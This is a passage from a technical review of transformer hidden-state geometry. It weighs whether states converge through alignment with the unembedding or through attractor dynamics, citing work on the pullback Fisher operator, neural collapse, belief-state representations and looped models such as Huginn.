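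Before the last layer, other parts of the model use these directions too. Cancedda examined LLaMA-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and called the bottom 5% of the directions "dark". In the 13-billion-parameter model, the feed-forward network in layer 3 adds a very long, almost entirely dark vector to the state of the first token. Attention heads can then attend to that token, which researchers call an attention sink, when no other token has useful information for them. The vector remains until the last few layers erase it.

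Removing the dark directions from the residual stream raised the loss sharply in many layers. To find out why, Cancedda swapped the dark components between different texts at the same positions. The first token's state is identical in every text, so the swap left it unchanged, and the loss no longer rose sharply. The sharp rise returned when Cancedda removed the dark directions from the first token alone. In the middle of the network, the dark directions therefore appear mainly to support the sink. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) notes that these experiments did not establish what the dark directions do at later positions, including the last one, where the model makes its prediction.

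### Following a change through the remaining layers

The unembedding alone does not show which directions of an earlier layer's state the prediction depends on, because the remaining layers act on that state first. In a toy example, the unembedding rows for Paris and London differ by (1, 2), so their logit difference at the output depends on how far the state extends in that direction, ignoring normalisation. The earlier layer stored (8, 6) as (−6, 8), rotated by 90°, so the same logit difference depends there on the direction (−2, 1), which is perpendicular to (1, 2). A split based on the unembedding would label this direction irrelevant, even though it is the only one that decides between Paris and London.

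The remedy is to trace small changes forward. The Jacobian J of the remaining computation converts a small change δh at layer l into a change of the centred logits, J δh. Weighting the result by probability, as in the Fisher term, gives

KL ≈ ½ δhᵀ K δh, where K = Jᵀ (diag(p) − p pᵀ) J

The matrix diag(p) − p pᵀ, where p is the list of token probabilities, plays the same role as the weights in F. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) calls K the pullback Fisher operator because it pulls a measure of change at the output back to an earlier layer. *FishBack* (2026) derives the same matrix to calculate how much an edit to a hidden state disturbs the prediction.

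At the final pre-unembedding state, K is simply the covariance of the unembedding rows, with each row weighted by its token's probability, as *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) sets out. For an even split between "cup" and "glass" it becomes

K = ¼ (w_cup − w_glass)(w_cup − w_glass)ᵀ

where w_cup and w_glass are the two rows. This matrix responds to only one direction, even if the state has thousands. All the others are prediction-null: a small step along them leaves the prediction almost unchanged. Two states with the same output therefore have room to differ, though training may still push them together.

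Mudarisov and colleagues describe the low-loss states around a successful trajectory as a tube that is thin in the sensitive directions and thick in the prediction-null ones. Computing K in full is impractical, but finding its leading directions only requires multiplying K by one vector at a time. Each multiplication carries the vector forward through the remaining layers, weights the logit changes by probability, and carries the result back.

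They applied this to ten models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using text from Wikipedia and the web. At each layer they made changes of equal length to the hidden state, some within the leading directions of K and others at right angles to them. Changes within the leading directions altered the prediction orders of magnitude more at almost every layer, and the gap usually widened toward the output. The effective number of sensitive directions, calculated as the participation ratio of K's eigenvalues, also grew with depth but stayed far below the number of dimensions in the hidden state.

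Mudarisov and colleagues chose the first group of directions for its effect on the prediction, so some gap was guaranteed, but its size and growth are informative. They interpret the growth as increasing alignment with the readout, but there are two simpler explanations. First, with fewer layers left, a change in a null direction has less opportunity to affect a sensitive one. Second, their operator covers the hidden states at every position up to the target, not just the last. Near the top of the network, earlier positions have almost no attention layers left through which to influence the prediction, so changes there have little effect on it, whatever happens to the last state.

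The checks support using K for small changes. For random changes, the quadratic formula predicted the KL divergence well at moderate sizes, but the effects of the smallest changes were too close to numerical noise to measure reliably. Along the leading directions, where even small changes have a measurable effect, the formula was most accurate for the smallest changes and generally became less accurate as they grew. The formula alone poorly predicted changes in the loss on the actual next token, because these depend mainly on the gradient of that loss.

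Neither this experiment nor Xu's compares the states of different prompts. They show which differences would affect the prediction, but not whether the states differ in those directions or whether the layers shrink any differences.

### How to split a state for a convergence test

No published split is reliable enough on its own, but combining them gives a reasonable procedure:

1. Compute K for the hidden state at the last position only, and average it over prompts with the same output and matched prompts with different outputs.
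2. Rank directions by their sensitivity multiplied by how much the states vary along them, and assign those that make up, say, 99% of the total to the readout part.
3. Add the directions that separate the leading 50 or so candidates of these prompts, traced back through the remaining layers with the same Jacobian.
4. Exchange what is left between prompts with different outputs. If the predictions change noticeably, move more directions into the readout part and try again.

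Researchers can then measure whether states that lead to the same output converge in the remainder more than states from the matched prompts do. They should subtract the average state first, so that they don't mistake a component common to all prompts for convergence.

The second step follows a ranking that Xu tested by compressing the unembedding. Removing the fifth of the directions with the smallest singular values raised the loss by 0.11 to 1.24 nats more than removing a random fifth. Removing the directions with the smallest expected effect on the prediction instead raised the loss by 0.07 to 0.28 nats less than random removal.

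The third step is necessary because K is close to zero when a model assigns nearly all the probability to one token. If "Paris" has a probability of 99.9% and "London" 0.1%, the weight on the difference between them is 250 times smaller than with an even split. A state could then turn much further toward the row for "Paris" with hardly any effect on the prediction. That movement would count as prediction-null under the formula, even though it is readout alignment.

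The main weakness of K is that it describes small changes, while the states of two prompts can be far apart. The fourth step guards against this, but passing the check wouldn't prove that the split holds for every state between them. Averaging is also a weakness because each prompt has its own Jacobian and plausible tokens, so a varied set of prompts may together have so many sensitive directions that few others are left to measure. The 99% threshold and the number of candidates are arbitrary, so any result should hold across a range of values for both.

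By design, the procedure assigns doubtful cases to the readout, so convergence in the remainder would be fairly strong evidence that alignment with the next-token prediction is not the whole explanation. Finding no convergence there would be much less informative, since an attractor could act entirely within the readout part. K measures only the effect on the next token, so even convergence in the remainder would not rule out the broader form of readout alignment, in which states turn toward words the model will use later.

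## Can alignment with the unembedding produce the convergence by itself?

Alignment with the unembedding can make hidden states converge in angle even if no layer shrinks any difference between them. For prompts with exactly the same output distribution, it usually forces the states to converge at the last step. It is a weaker explanation for why states separate by class before they align with the unembedding, and it does not explain why models keep distinctions that aren't needed to predict the next token.

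### Adding the same vector to two states

Take two states of length 10 at right angles to each other. Suppose the late layers add the same vector of length s to both, perpendicular to each. If both prompts lead to "Paris", this could be the vector that raises the score of "Paris". The difference between the states stays the same, because the added vector cancels when we subtract one state from the other. But their inner product rises from 0 to s², and each squared length rises from 100 to 100 + s², so

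cos θ = s² / (100 + s²)

| Length of the shared vector | Distance | Cosine | Distance after scaling to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 14.1 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 14.1 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

By angle, or by distance between unit-length states, this is strong convergence. Yet there is no contraction at all.

We can also write the cosine as 1 − 1/g², where g is the factor by which the states' length grows. In Oskin's GPT-2-size models, that length grew by a factor of 1.74 over the late layers. If all of that growth came from adding the same vector to two perpendicular states, their cosine would rise from 0 to 0.67.

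Real prompts would also receive updates they don't share. Suppose each state gains its own vector of length 10, perpendicular to everything else. With a shared vector of length 30, the distance between the states then grows from 14.1 to 20, but the cosine still reaches 0.82. The assumption of right angles is fairly realistic, since Lombardo and colleagues found that updates are nearly perpendicular to the states they are added to. Nobody has measured in those models how much of the update is shared by two prompts with the same next token.

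*From Associations to Activations* (2026) subtracts the average state at each layer before computing cosines. This removes only what all prompts have in common, so a vector shared only by the "Paris" prompts would mostly remain and still look like convergence.

### Same distribution, same final state

Some convergence follows simply from which prompts researchers choose to compare. Softmax gives two prompts the same probabilities only if their logits differ by a single constant c across the whole vocabulary. If n₁ and n₂ are the two normalised final states, then for every token u

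w_u · n₁ = w_u · n₂ + c

where w_u is the token's row of the unembedding. Subtracting the average of these equations over the vocabulary removes c and leaves

W (n₁ − n₂) = 0

where W is the centred unembedding. If W has full rank, every direction of the state changes at least one difference between logits, and the only solution is n₁ = n₂. Before a normalisation that only rescales, the two states must then point in exactly the same direction, although their lengths can differ. The Paris states (8, 6) and (4, 3) in the toy model are an example.

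The layers could have reached this point in many ways, for example by contracting the states, adding a shared vector or computing the two answers completely differently. So if researchers had selected the prompts because their output distributions were identical, perfect convergence of the final normalised states would be no evidence for an attractor.

The result is weaker when the distributions are only nearly equal. The distance between the normalised states is at most the length of the difference between their centred logits, divided by the smallest singular value of W. In the toy model with Berlin added, that singular value is 0.08, so a difference of length 0.1 between the centred logits could come from states about 1.2 apart, even though each normalised state has a length of only 1.73. Real unembeddings also have directions with little effect on the logits, and some have a few with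 almost none, as the previous section described. So two prompts can have noticeably different states even when their distributions look identical in practice.

If prompts share only their top token, the requirement is much looser. "Paris" comes first whenever

(w_Paris − w_u) · n > 0 for every other token u

Each inequality restricts the state to half of the space, and the states that satisfy all of them form a cone. In the two-number toy example, the cone for Paris is 117° wide. The states (2, −0.9) and (0.1, 2) both lie in it, although they are 111° apart.

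The cone narrows as the model becomes more confident. Those two states give Paris only slightly more than half of the probability. To give it at least 90%, a state in this toy example must lie within a wedge 27° wide. If a model became more certain of "Paris" after both prompts, their states would therefore turn toward each other without any other mechanism. With thousands of dimensions, even confident states can differ far more, because a prediction among a few plausible tokens depends on few directions.

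### What training does to states with the same next token

Language models learn by reducing the cross-entropy loss, −log p(v), where v is the token that actually comes next. If we treat the normalised state as free to move, a small training step of size η changes it in the direction described earlier for iterative refinement, the correct token's row minus the probability-weighted average row:

Δn = η ( w_v − Σ p(u) w_u )

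Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Embeddings*, interpret this as a form of contrastive learning, which pulls a context's state toward the observed token's row and pushes it away from the other rows. In their example, a sentence about a merger and a sentence about surgery both end in "done". They argue that the states just before "done" may become close even though the sentences differ in meaning, but they do not measure this pair.

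Being pulled toward the same row does not necessarily bring two states closer. For two contexts followed by the same token, the w_v terms cancel, and the gap between the states changes by

Δ(n₁ − n₂) = −η Σ ( p₁(u) − p₂(u) ) w_u

If the predictions already agree, both states move by the same vector, as in the shared-vector case, and the gap between them stays the same. Cross-entropy directly narrows the gap only to the extent that the predictions differ.

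Normalisation can produce the rest of the convergence, because with it, removing content that doesn't help the prediction lowers the loss. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, show its importance in a model with no layers. The model adds up a learned vector for each input feature, scales the sum to length 1 and computes a score for each label. They prove that if training reaches the lowest possible loss, all inputs with the same label end up at the same point, and the points for different labels are equally far apart. Without the scaling step, the model arranges the inputs by what they have in common.

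That end state is neural collapse. In image classifiers, hidden states converge within each class, the class averages spread out at equal angles, each average aligns with its class's row of the classifier, and the classifier ends up assigning each input to the class with the nearest average. Convergence and readout alignment therefore occur together as parts of the same solution.

Language modelling meets none of the usual conditions for neural collapse, which *Linguistic Collapse* lists as few classes relative to the number of dimensions, equally common classes, unambiguous labels, and training that continues well after the model stops making errors. A language model has tens of thousands of tokens of very unequal frequency, is trained on most text only a few times, and often faces several reasonable continuations. The paper's training data consists of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and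 GPT-4. More than half of the sequences begin with "Once upon a time", but a comma follows in only three-quarters of those.

The 230 models in this experiment had at most 205 million parameters. As the models got wider and were trained for longer, the measured spread among hidden states with the same next token fell sharply, but the average alignment between a token's mean state and its unembedding row did not consistently improve. This is evidence against the simplest version of readout alignment, which predicts that both should improve together.

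There are two reasons not to make too much of the mismatch. One is that the best state for a token need not point along its row. In the toy model, the direction that makes Paris most probable is 10° away from the row for Paris, because the state also has to avoid London. With 29,233 tokens and at most 1,024 dimensions, such compromises are unavoidable. The other is the measure of spread itself:

(σ_c² + σ_c′²) / ( 2 ‖μ_c − μ_c′‖⁴ )

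Here σ² is the variance of the states for one next token and μ is their mean. The denominator has a fourth power, whereas a pure ratio of spread to separation would have a square. As a result, doubling the length of every vector cuts the measure to a quarter, although the relative positions of the states have not changed. The class means grew longer with width and training, so part of the apparent convergence may only reflect longer vectors.

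Training evidently pushes hidden states to converge, but Abrahao's measurements showed that ordinary language models are far from giving the same hidden state to all contexts with the same next token.

Readout alignment can group prompts by subject when each prompt has several plausible next tokens. Zhao and colleagues point out that "San Francisco is famous for its" could continue with "skyscrapers", "beaches" or "restaurants". Training pulls the prompt's hidden state toward the unembedding rows of all three, and does the same to any other context that shares these continuations. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the theory of neural collapse to contexts with several possible next tokens. In the extended theory, the arrangement of states follows from the singular vectors of a matrix that records which tokens follow which contexts, and these vectors correspond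 to concepts. Clusters of prompts on one subject, like those for fictional worlds, could therefore reflect overlapping sets of likely next tokens even if the top tokens differ.

### Classes that separate before they align

In classification tasks, states separate by label well before they align with the unembedding. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* tracks both properties across the layers of seven Llama and Gemma models with up to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt contained eight worked examples followed by a new case, such as a film review to label "positive" or "negative". Alignment began to rise only after separation had levelled off, the same order as in *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval*.

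Hidden states can also be separable by label without being aligned with the unembedding. In Llama2-70B, accuracy was about 80 percentage points higher with the worked examples than without them, but a classifier could separate the hidden states by label almost equally well in both settings. Without the examples, the hidden states for positive and negative reviews already differed, but along a direction that the unembedding did not use to choose between the label words.

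The researchers then switched off different kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads attend to the token just before the current one. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, which in these prompts is a label.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Main effect on the hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | |
| Random heads | 79% | Negligible |
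| Top 10% of previous-token heads | 33% | Less separation by label |
| Top 10% of induction heads | 2.5% | Much less alignment, separation largely intact |

Readout alignment thus cannot be what separates the classes, since separation comes first and survives when alignment is destroyed. But separation alone isn't convergence.

The effective number of dimensions that the states occupy is a better indication of convergence. With worked examples, it rose in the early layers and began to fall at about the depth where alignment improved. Without examples, it kept rising. This timing favours readout alignment, and the induction heads may explain how it happens. If they copy the same label into the state of every positive review, they add a shared vector to those states, which reduces the angles between them without contraction.

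When symbols such as "@" and "#" replaced the labels in the examples, alignment rose much less after the transition, but the effective dimension still rose and then fell. Something other than alignment with the label rows may help to concentrate the states. However, effective dimension describes all the states at once, so we can't tell whether states with the same label moved closer together or the whole set came to vary along fewer directions.

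The last few layers also partly reversed the trend. They weakened directions related to the labels, brought back unrelated ones and slightly reduced the accuracy of the logit lens. So even in a task with few possible answers, alignment does not increase all the way to the output.

### Distinctions the next token does not need

If readout alignment were all that shaped hidden states, a model would have no reason to distinguish two contexts with the same next-token distribution. Experiments with hidden Markov models show that it often does. A hidden Markov model generates tokens while moving between states that an observer can't see. The observer can only maintain a belief state, a list of probabilities for the possible hidden states, and update it after each token x:

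η′ = η T(x) / sum of the entries of η T(x)

Here η is the old belief state, written as a row vector, and T(x) is the matrix of probabilities of producing x while moving from one hidden state to another.

A process repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. After seeing "01" at the start of a sequence, an observer knows that a random bit comes next. After seeing "10", the observer can't tell whether the next token is the pattern's fixed 0 or its fixed 1, and each has a probability of 50%. The two sequences therefore lead to the same next-token prediction but different belief states. After "01", the token after next is certain to be 0, whereas after "10" it has only a 25% chance of being 0.

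In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on such processes and looked for a linear map from the hidden states to the correct belief states. One process produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the beliefs recovered from the transformer closely matched distances between the true beliefs (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but not distances between next-token predictions (R² of 0.31).

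However, they had to combine the hidden states of all layers to recover these beliefs, because no single layer, including the last, represented them well. Shai and colleagues had expected that the last layer might lose distinctions irrelevant to the next token. Alignment with the unembedding does not require this loss. With only two possible tokens, the prediction depends on a single direction of the final hidden state, so the model could have kept the beliefs in the other directions. If the model merged states that differ only in these irrelevant distinctions, they would have converged in directions that don't affect the prediction. But a poor linear fit does not show that the states merged, especially when the earlier layers fit poorly too.

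The same kind of structure appears in large models that were never trained on these processes. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* tested six models on 20,000-token sequences of letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. A linear map recovered the belief states from the hidden states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Accuracy became high in the early to middle layers and stayed high.

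To check that this was not just the next-token prediction in another form, they calculated how well the true next-token probabilities alone could predict the belief state. The hidden states predicted it better in two of the four families of processes, and for about half of the processes in a third. In the last family, the belief state and the next-token probabilities contain the same information, so no advantage was possible and none appeared.

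These measurements probably overstate how faithfully the models track beliefs. The linear map scored surprisingly well on sequences with little or no hidden structure, and for some processes outside the main set it scored no higher than on those sequences. For one process, R² fell from 0.88 to 0.64 when the map was tested on a separate stretch of the sequence. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) reports that beliefs about a planted hidden variable are also linearly readable in a model trained on text that resembles ordinary language, though these beliefs are a noisy version of the ideal ones.

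Keeping these distinctions helps a model predict later tokens. Attention can read the hidden states at earlier positions, so information with no bearing on the next token can still improve a prediction several tokens later. Only the state after the last layer cannot help in this way, because no further layer reads it.

Hidden states can converge in angle and still encode belief states. In the shared-vector calculation, the difference between two states stays the same however long the shared vector becomes, and a linear map can recover it equally well when the cosine is 0.9. The belief experiments do show that the late layers of these models don't generally merge all contexts with the same next-token prediction. In a model whose centred unembedding has full rank, any difference that remains in the final normalised state must change the probability of some token, but that token could be one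 the process never produces.

One result from the large-model experiments looks more like attractor dynamics. In the Qwen and Llama models, changing the encoded belief in roughly the first third of the layers had no lasting effect, because later layers restored the next-token log-probabilities that the original text implied. But the change left the rest of each hidden state intact, so those layers may have recomputed the belief from the original tokens. The recovery also began well before the late layers.

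### Crossing output with concept

To separate the influence of the next token from that of the subject, we would need prompts in which the two vary independently. For example:

| Subject | Next token "Paris" | Next token "Rome" |
|---|---|---|
| Monuments | The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of | To see the Colosseum, tourists travel to |
| Football | In 2012, Zlatan Ibrahimović left Milan for a club in | Francesco Totti spent his whole career at a club from |

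Two prompts in the same column share only a next token, two in the same row share only a subject, and diagonal pairs share neither, so they serve as the baseline. If states converge only because they align with the next token, column pairs should become more similar with depth than diagonal pairs, and row pairs should not. Attractors for concepts would draw row pairs together. Both effects could occur in one model.

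Nobody appears to have run this full comparison on the late hidden states of a large language model. The multiple-choice questions that Doimo and colleagues used contain all four kinds of pair, since questions on any subject can have any answer letter. The hidden states clustered by subject in early layers and by answer letter in later ones, which favours the output as the explanation. But Doimo and colleagues compared groupings without measuring how far each kind of pair moved.

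Zhao and colleagues came closest to a controlled version, in small transformers with invented languages. In the simplest language, each input has one of two colours and one of four shapes, and each combination has its own label. A red circle and a red square therefore share an attribute but have unrelated labels. The researchers compared pairs like this with pairs that shared neither colour nor shape:

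gap = average similarity of pairs with a shared attribute − average similarity of pairs with none

All pairs in this calculation had different labels, so the gap could not come from a shared output. It rose early in training, then shrank as the states increasingly grouped by exact label. Two more complex languages, one with a fixed word order and one with nested phrases, gave the same general result, although some grouping by attribute remained at the end of training. Grouping by label was usually strongest near the output. Grouping by attribute persisted in the early and middle layers for the colours and shapes, but in the other two languages the upper layers often showed both kinds of grouping.

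This experiment covers only half of the table, because inputs with the same label always had the same attributes, so no pair shared an output without sharing a concept. The models also trained on the same examples for up to 10,000 passes, whereas large language models see most of their text only a few times. Large models may therefore stay in something like the early phase, with states grouped by shared attributes as well as by output.

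The layerless model from the same paper weakens the attractor explanation more. It has no layers that could pull states into an attractor, yet it went through the same two phases, grouping inputs first by attribute and then by label. Grouping by concept across different outputs can therefore arise just because related inputs contribute similar vectors, so finding that row pairs are closer than diagonal pairs would not be enough to establish an attractor.

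In other examples, the output is the same but the concepts differ. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, developed a method that ranks candidate phrases by how well they match a hidden state. They gave a model two puzzles with the same final answer, "Noor is the youngest", but one puzzle contained a contradiction. At intermediate layers, the method found "contradiction between the statements" for the inconsistent puzzle and "youngest person" for the other. For two counting problems with the same answer, the states matched a formula for combinations in one and a formula for permutations in the other.

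These are individual cases, and the method misses many concepts. In a benchmark of 2,400 prompts, it ranked the correct concept in its top ten for an average of 37% or 55% of prompts, depending on the lens. The examples also don't show how similar the states were overall, or whether the differences lasted until the late layers. One lens scores a state by its average effect on later output, so the concepts it finds lie in directions that influence what the model might say. These concepts are therefore consistent with readout alignment toward later words.

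*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a crossed design can work in a large model. Its prompts independently vary the token and its abstract role in a pattern. Some attention heads produced similar outputs when the role was the same, while the outputs of others followed the literal token. However, each head's output is only one contribution to the residual stream, and the hidden state is the sum of all the contributions.

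A full test would need many different endings in every cell of the table and would have to apply the split from the previous section at each layer. Even then, the hidden states of two football prompts could both align with words such as "goal" or "season" that are likely to appear a few tokens later. To rule this out, researchers would have to include prompts that share a subject but have different likely continuations well beyond the next token.

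## What would count as a genuine attractor in a stack of layers?

The crossed design could show which prompts' hidden states converge, but an attractor also requires that the layers bring a displaced state back, which the design doesn't test. The usual definition of an attractor assumes a rule that repeats forever, so the definition must be adapted before anyone can test for an attractor in an ordinary transformer.

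### Fixed points, basins and contraction

Applying the map x → 0.5x + 1 repeatedly takes 10 to 6, 4, 3 and 2.5, and takes −6 to −2, 0, 1 and 1.5. Both sequences approach 2, which is a fixed point because the map leaves it unchanged (0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2).

The map is also a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the distance between any two points by at most a constant c below 1:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ c |x − y|

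Here c is 0.5. Like the contractive maps that Chytas and Singh fitted, this map has a single fixed point that attracts every starting point. A set's basin of attraction is all the starting points that lead to it, so the basin of this fixed point is the whole number line.

An invariant set is one that the map carries onto itself. A fixed point is the smallest example. An invariant set doesn't necessarily attract nearby points. For example, the map x → −x carries the pair 3 and −3 onto itself, but a point that starts at 3.1 always stays 0.1 away from the pair. An attractor is an invariant set whose basin includes every point close enough to it.

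A map can have attractors without being a contraction. The map x → 1.5x − 0.5x³ has attracting fixed points at 1 and −1 and a repelling one at 0. Two points that start at 0.1 and −0.1 are almost 2 apart after eight steps, because they lie in different basins. If each concept had its own attractor, the layers should likewise push some similar states apart.

Labovich (2026) points out in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* that a single contraction that ignores its input after the first step gives the same output for every input. A language model therefore could not work this way. Labovich distinguishes an autonomous loop, which receives only its own last state, from a recall loop, which also receives the original input at every step. For almost all weights, the fixed points of an autonomous loop are isolated, so the input can only determine which basin of attraction the state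 starts in, whereas in a recall loop the fixed point itself can shift with the input. The last position of an ordinary transformer is closer to a recall loop, because attention keeps bringing in information from the rest of the prompt.

In more than one dimension, small displacements from a fixed point can shrink eventually without shrinking at every step. They eventually die out if the spectral radius of the Jacobian there, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. The Jacobian's operator norm is the largest factor by which one step can lengthen a small displacement. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 4) and (0, 0.5) has a spectral radius of 0.5, but it turns the displacement (0, 1) into (4, 0.5). The displacement doesn't become shorter than its original length until the sixth step, and a late stretch of a transformer may have only six layers. *Spectral Margins and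 Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) reports that the spectral radius and operator norm are far apart in the looped models it examines.

### What changes in an ordinary transformer

Since every layer has its own weights, a state that one layer leaves unchanged will usually change in the next. Weak contraction also has a limited effect over a small number of layers. If ten layers each shrink a displacement by 5%, 60% of it remains, compared with 0.1% if each layer halves it.

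Attention also makes the map at the last position depend on the other tokens, so two prompts have different maps. Suppose the layers repeatedly apply x → 0.5x + 1 to one prompt's state and x → 0.5x + 2 to another's. Both maps halve every displacement, but even if the two states start at the same point, they approach 2 and 4. Contraction removes the effect of a state's starting point, but it makes two prompts' states converge only if the layers also give them similar input. So if one prompt's state returns after being displaced, that doesn't show whether another prompt's state would end up in the same place.

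The residual connection also makes contraction harder. Written as a residual update, the map x → 0.5x + 1 adds 1 − 0.5x to the state, so the update has to subtract half of any displacement. If the update doesn't respond to the displacement, the displacement passes through unchanged. The state is normalised before each layer, so if it becomes five times longer, a displacement of the same length is five times smaller in the layer's input, and the layer has to respond five times as strongly to cancel it.

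Repeating such a layer forever would not usually produce a fixed point either, as Kim (2026) explains in *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*. At a fixed point, every entry of the update must be zero. But the update depends only on the normalised state, which has at least one fewer degree of freedom than the state has entries, so the equations typically have no solution. Kim's model avoids this by letting the state decay a little at each step.

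Without such a decay, a state's direction can still settle. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* describes this as an illusion of convergence. In randomly initialised models that repeated their layers without receiving the input again, successive states had high cosine similarity because their length grew without limit, so each new update hardly changed their direction. States that pointed in quite different directions would all settle in this way.

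### Contraction toward a moving target

We can let the layers differ by replacing the constant 1 with a number c(l) that changes from layer to layer:

x → 0.5x + c(l)

| Layer | c(l) | Fixed point of this layer alone | State that started at 10 | State that started at −6 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 10 | −6 | 16 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | −2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | −2 | −4 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
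| 4 | 4 | 8 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 |

The gap between the two states halves at every layer, but each layer pulls them toward a different fixed point. As a result, neither state settles, and both end far from the last layer's fixed point.

The closest exact notion is the pullback attractor, which mathematicians use for systems whose rule changes over time. *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks* (2020) defines it as a family of sets A(l), one for each time step, that the system carries into one another. To find A(l), we keep the time l fixed and start the system earlier and earlier. Whatever bounded set of starting points we choose, the states at time l must come arbitrarily close to A(l). In the example, if the layers extended endlessly into the past, A(l) would be the single point

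c(l) + 0.5 c(l−1) + 0.25 c(l−2) + …

With c(l) always equal to 1, the sum is 2, the original fixed point.

*On the dimension of pullback attractors in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that if a network has the echo state property, meaning that each input sequence allows only one history of states, its pullback attractor is a single point at each time. In general, the existence of a pullback attractor is a weak claim. *Asymptotic behaviour of dynamical systems with plastic self-organising vector fields* (2018) gives a sufficient condition: a bounded region that every trajectory enters and never leaves. Even a rotation of a sphere has a pullback attractor, the whole sphere. So finding that the sets A(l) exist is uninformative unless they are also small. The 2018 paper also notes that pullback attractors reflect a system's past and give little information about its future.

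A transformer has no endless past, since its first layer acts on the token embeddings. For a real model, we need a definition that covers a limited range of layers, from a to b. Displace a prompt's last-position state at layer a, giving h′(a) in place of h(a), and run the remaining layers on both versions. The earlier positions stay the same, because a language model's attention only looks backward. Then compute

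R = ‖h′(b) − h(b)‖ / ‖h′(a) − h(a)‖

The layers contract around this trajectory if R is clearly below 1 for every displacement up to some stated size. A group of prompts shares a finite-time attractor if the layers contract around each prompt's trajectory and the undisturbed states all end in one region that is small compared with the spread of other prompts' states at layer b.

R is deliberately based on raw distances. If the state grows fivefold while the layers don't change the displacement, the displacement becomes a fifth as large relative to the state's length, but R is still 1. This dilution can reduce the displacement's effect on the prediction without any layer pulling the state back.

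### Contraction and the readout are separate questions

Whether layers contract is independent of whether the readout determines where states go. Four simple updates illustrate the possible combinations. Here w is the unembedding row for "Paris", and m is a direction the readout hardly uses, perhaps one for French landmarks.

| | The readout defines the target | The readout does not define the target |
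|---|---|---|
| Layers contract | h → 0.5h + 0.5w: attractor at the readout direction | h → 0.5h + 0.5m: attractor independent of the readout |
| Layers do not contract | h → h + w: pure readout alignment | h → h + m: shared content that is unrelated to the next token |

Repeating any of these updates brings states closer in angle. For the two Paris states in the two-number toy model, five steps of h → h + w reduce the angle from 90° to 14° but leave the distance at 3.16, as in the shared-vector calculation. Five steps of h → 0.5h + 0.5w reduce the angle to 2.5° and the distance to 0.1. We therefore can't tell from a smaller angle which row a model belongs in, but a displacement test can distinguish them.

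The attractor explanation in its original form belongs in the upper right cell. In the upper left cell, both explanations are partly true. The lower right cell covers convergence outside the output directions without an attractor, which could happen if attention copied the same landmark features into both Paris prompts.

The columns are harder to tell apart than the rows, because m might be used for a later prediction. A model can also belong in several cells if its layers contract displacements in some directions and leave them unchanged in others.

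### Models that repeat one block

Some transformers do apply the same layers repeatedly, which makes the usual definitions directly testable. A deep equilibrium model is the extreme case. Its state is the solution z of

z = F(z; x)

where x is the input, and a numerical solver searches for that solution. *Solve the Loop* (2026) describes a version for language. A backbone network proposes an output embedding, and a second module refines it until another application would hardly change it. Here the designers have built in the fixed point, so its presence is no evidence about what ordinary training produces.

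The recurrent-depth model Huginn is a better case, because its training rewards only correct predictions. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, gave it 3.5 billion parameters and three parts. Two opening layers turn the prompt into a vector e for each token, a block of four layers then runs as often as the user likes, and two closing layers produce the prediction. The repeated block computes

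s(i) = R(e, s(i−1))

It starts from random noise s(0) and receives e again at every pass. The number of passes varied during training and averaged 32.

Geiping and colleagues followed individual tokens for many passes and saw three kinds of motion. Many states settled at a fixed point, while others, such as the state at the "3" in a mathematics question about a "3 egg omelette", went into an orbit. A few drifted steadily in one direction. Geiping and colleagues call these sliders and suggest that the model could use them to count passes. The same fixed points, orbits or drifts reappeared when they restarted the block from different noise, which is good evidence of attraction, but they inspected only a few examples.

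*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* examines four looped models. Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama that other researchers had converted into a looped model settled quickly, while Ouro kept drifting. In the models that settle, each layer of the block has a separate fixed point, so the state traces the same closed path on every pass. For example, if a block applies x → 0.5x + 1 and then x → 0.5x + 4, the state approaches 4 after the first layer and 6 after the second.

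Orbits and sliders were very rare. On school mathematics questions, about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens failed to settle. With the long persona prompt that Geiping and colleagues had used for their orbit plots, the figure rose to 0.14%, and 2.8% of the questions had at least one such token. The researchers warn that these percentages depend heavily on their detection settings. Their algorithm counts a token as settled if its state has a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 to its final state for at least 90% of the passes. This threshold allows an angle of up to 18°, so a small orbit would count as a fixed point.

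Feeding the input back in seems to stabilise most of these models. In randomly initialised networks, every arrangement of normalisations was unstable without it, and most became stable with it, though Ouro's did not. In small Parcae models trained by the same researchers, a single number ρ sets how much of the old state survives each pass. With ρ at 0.25, the states stayed bounded and the predictions stayed good for up to 128 passes, although training used at most 16. With ρ at 1, as in an ordinary residual stream, the states kept growing and the predictions deteriorated beyond the trained range.

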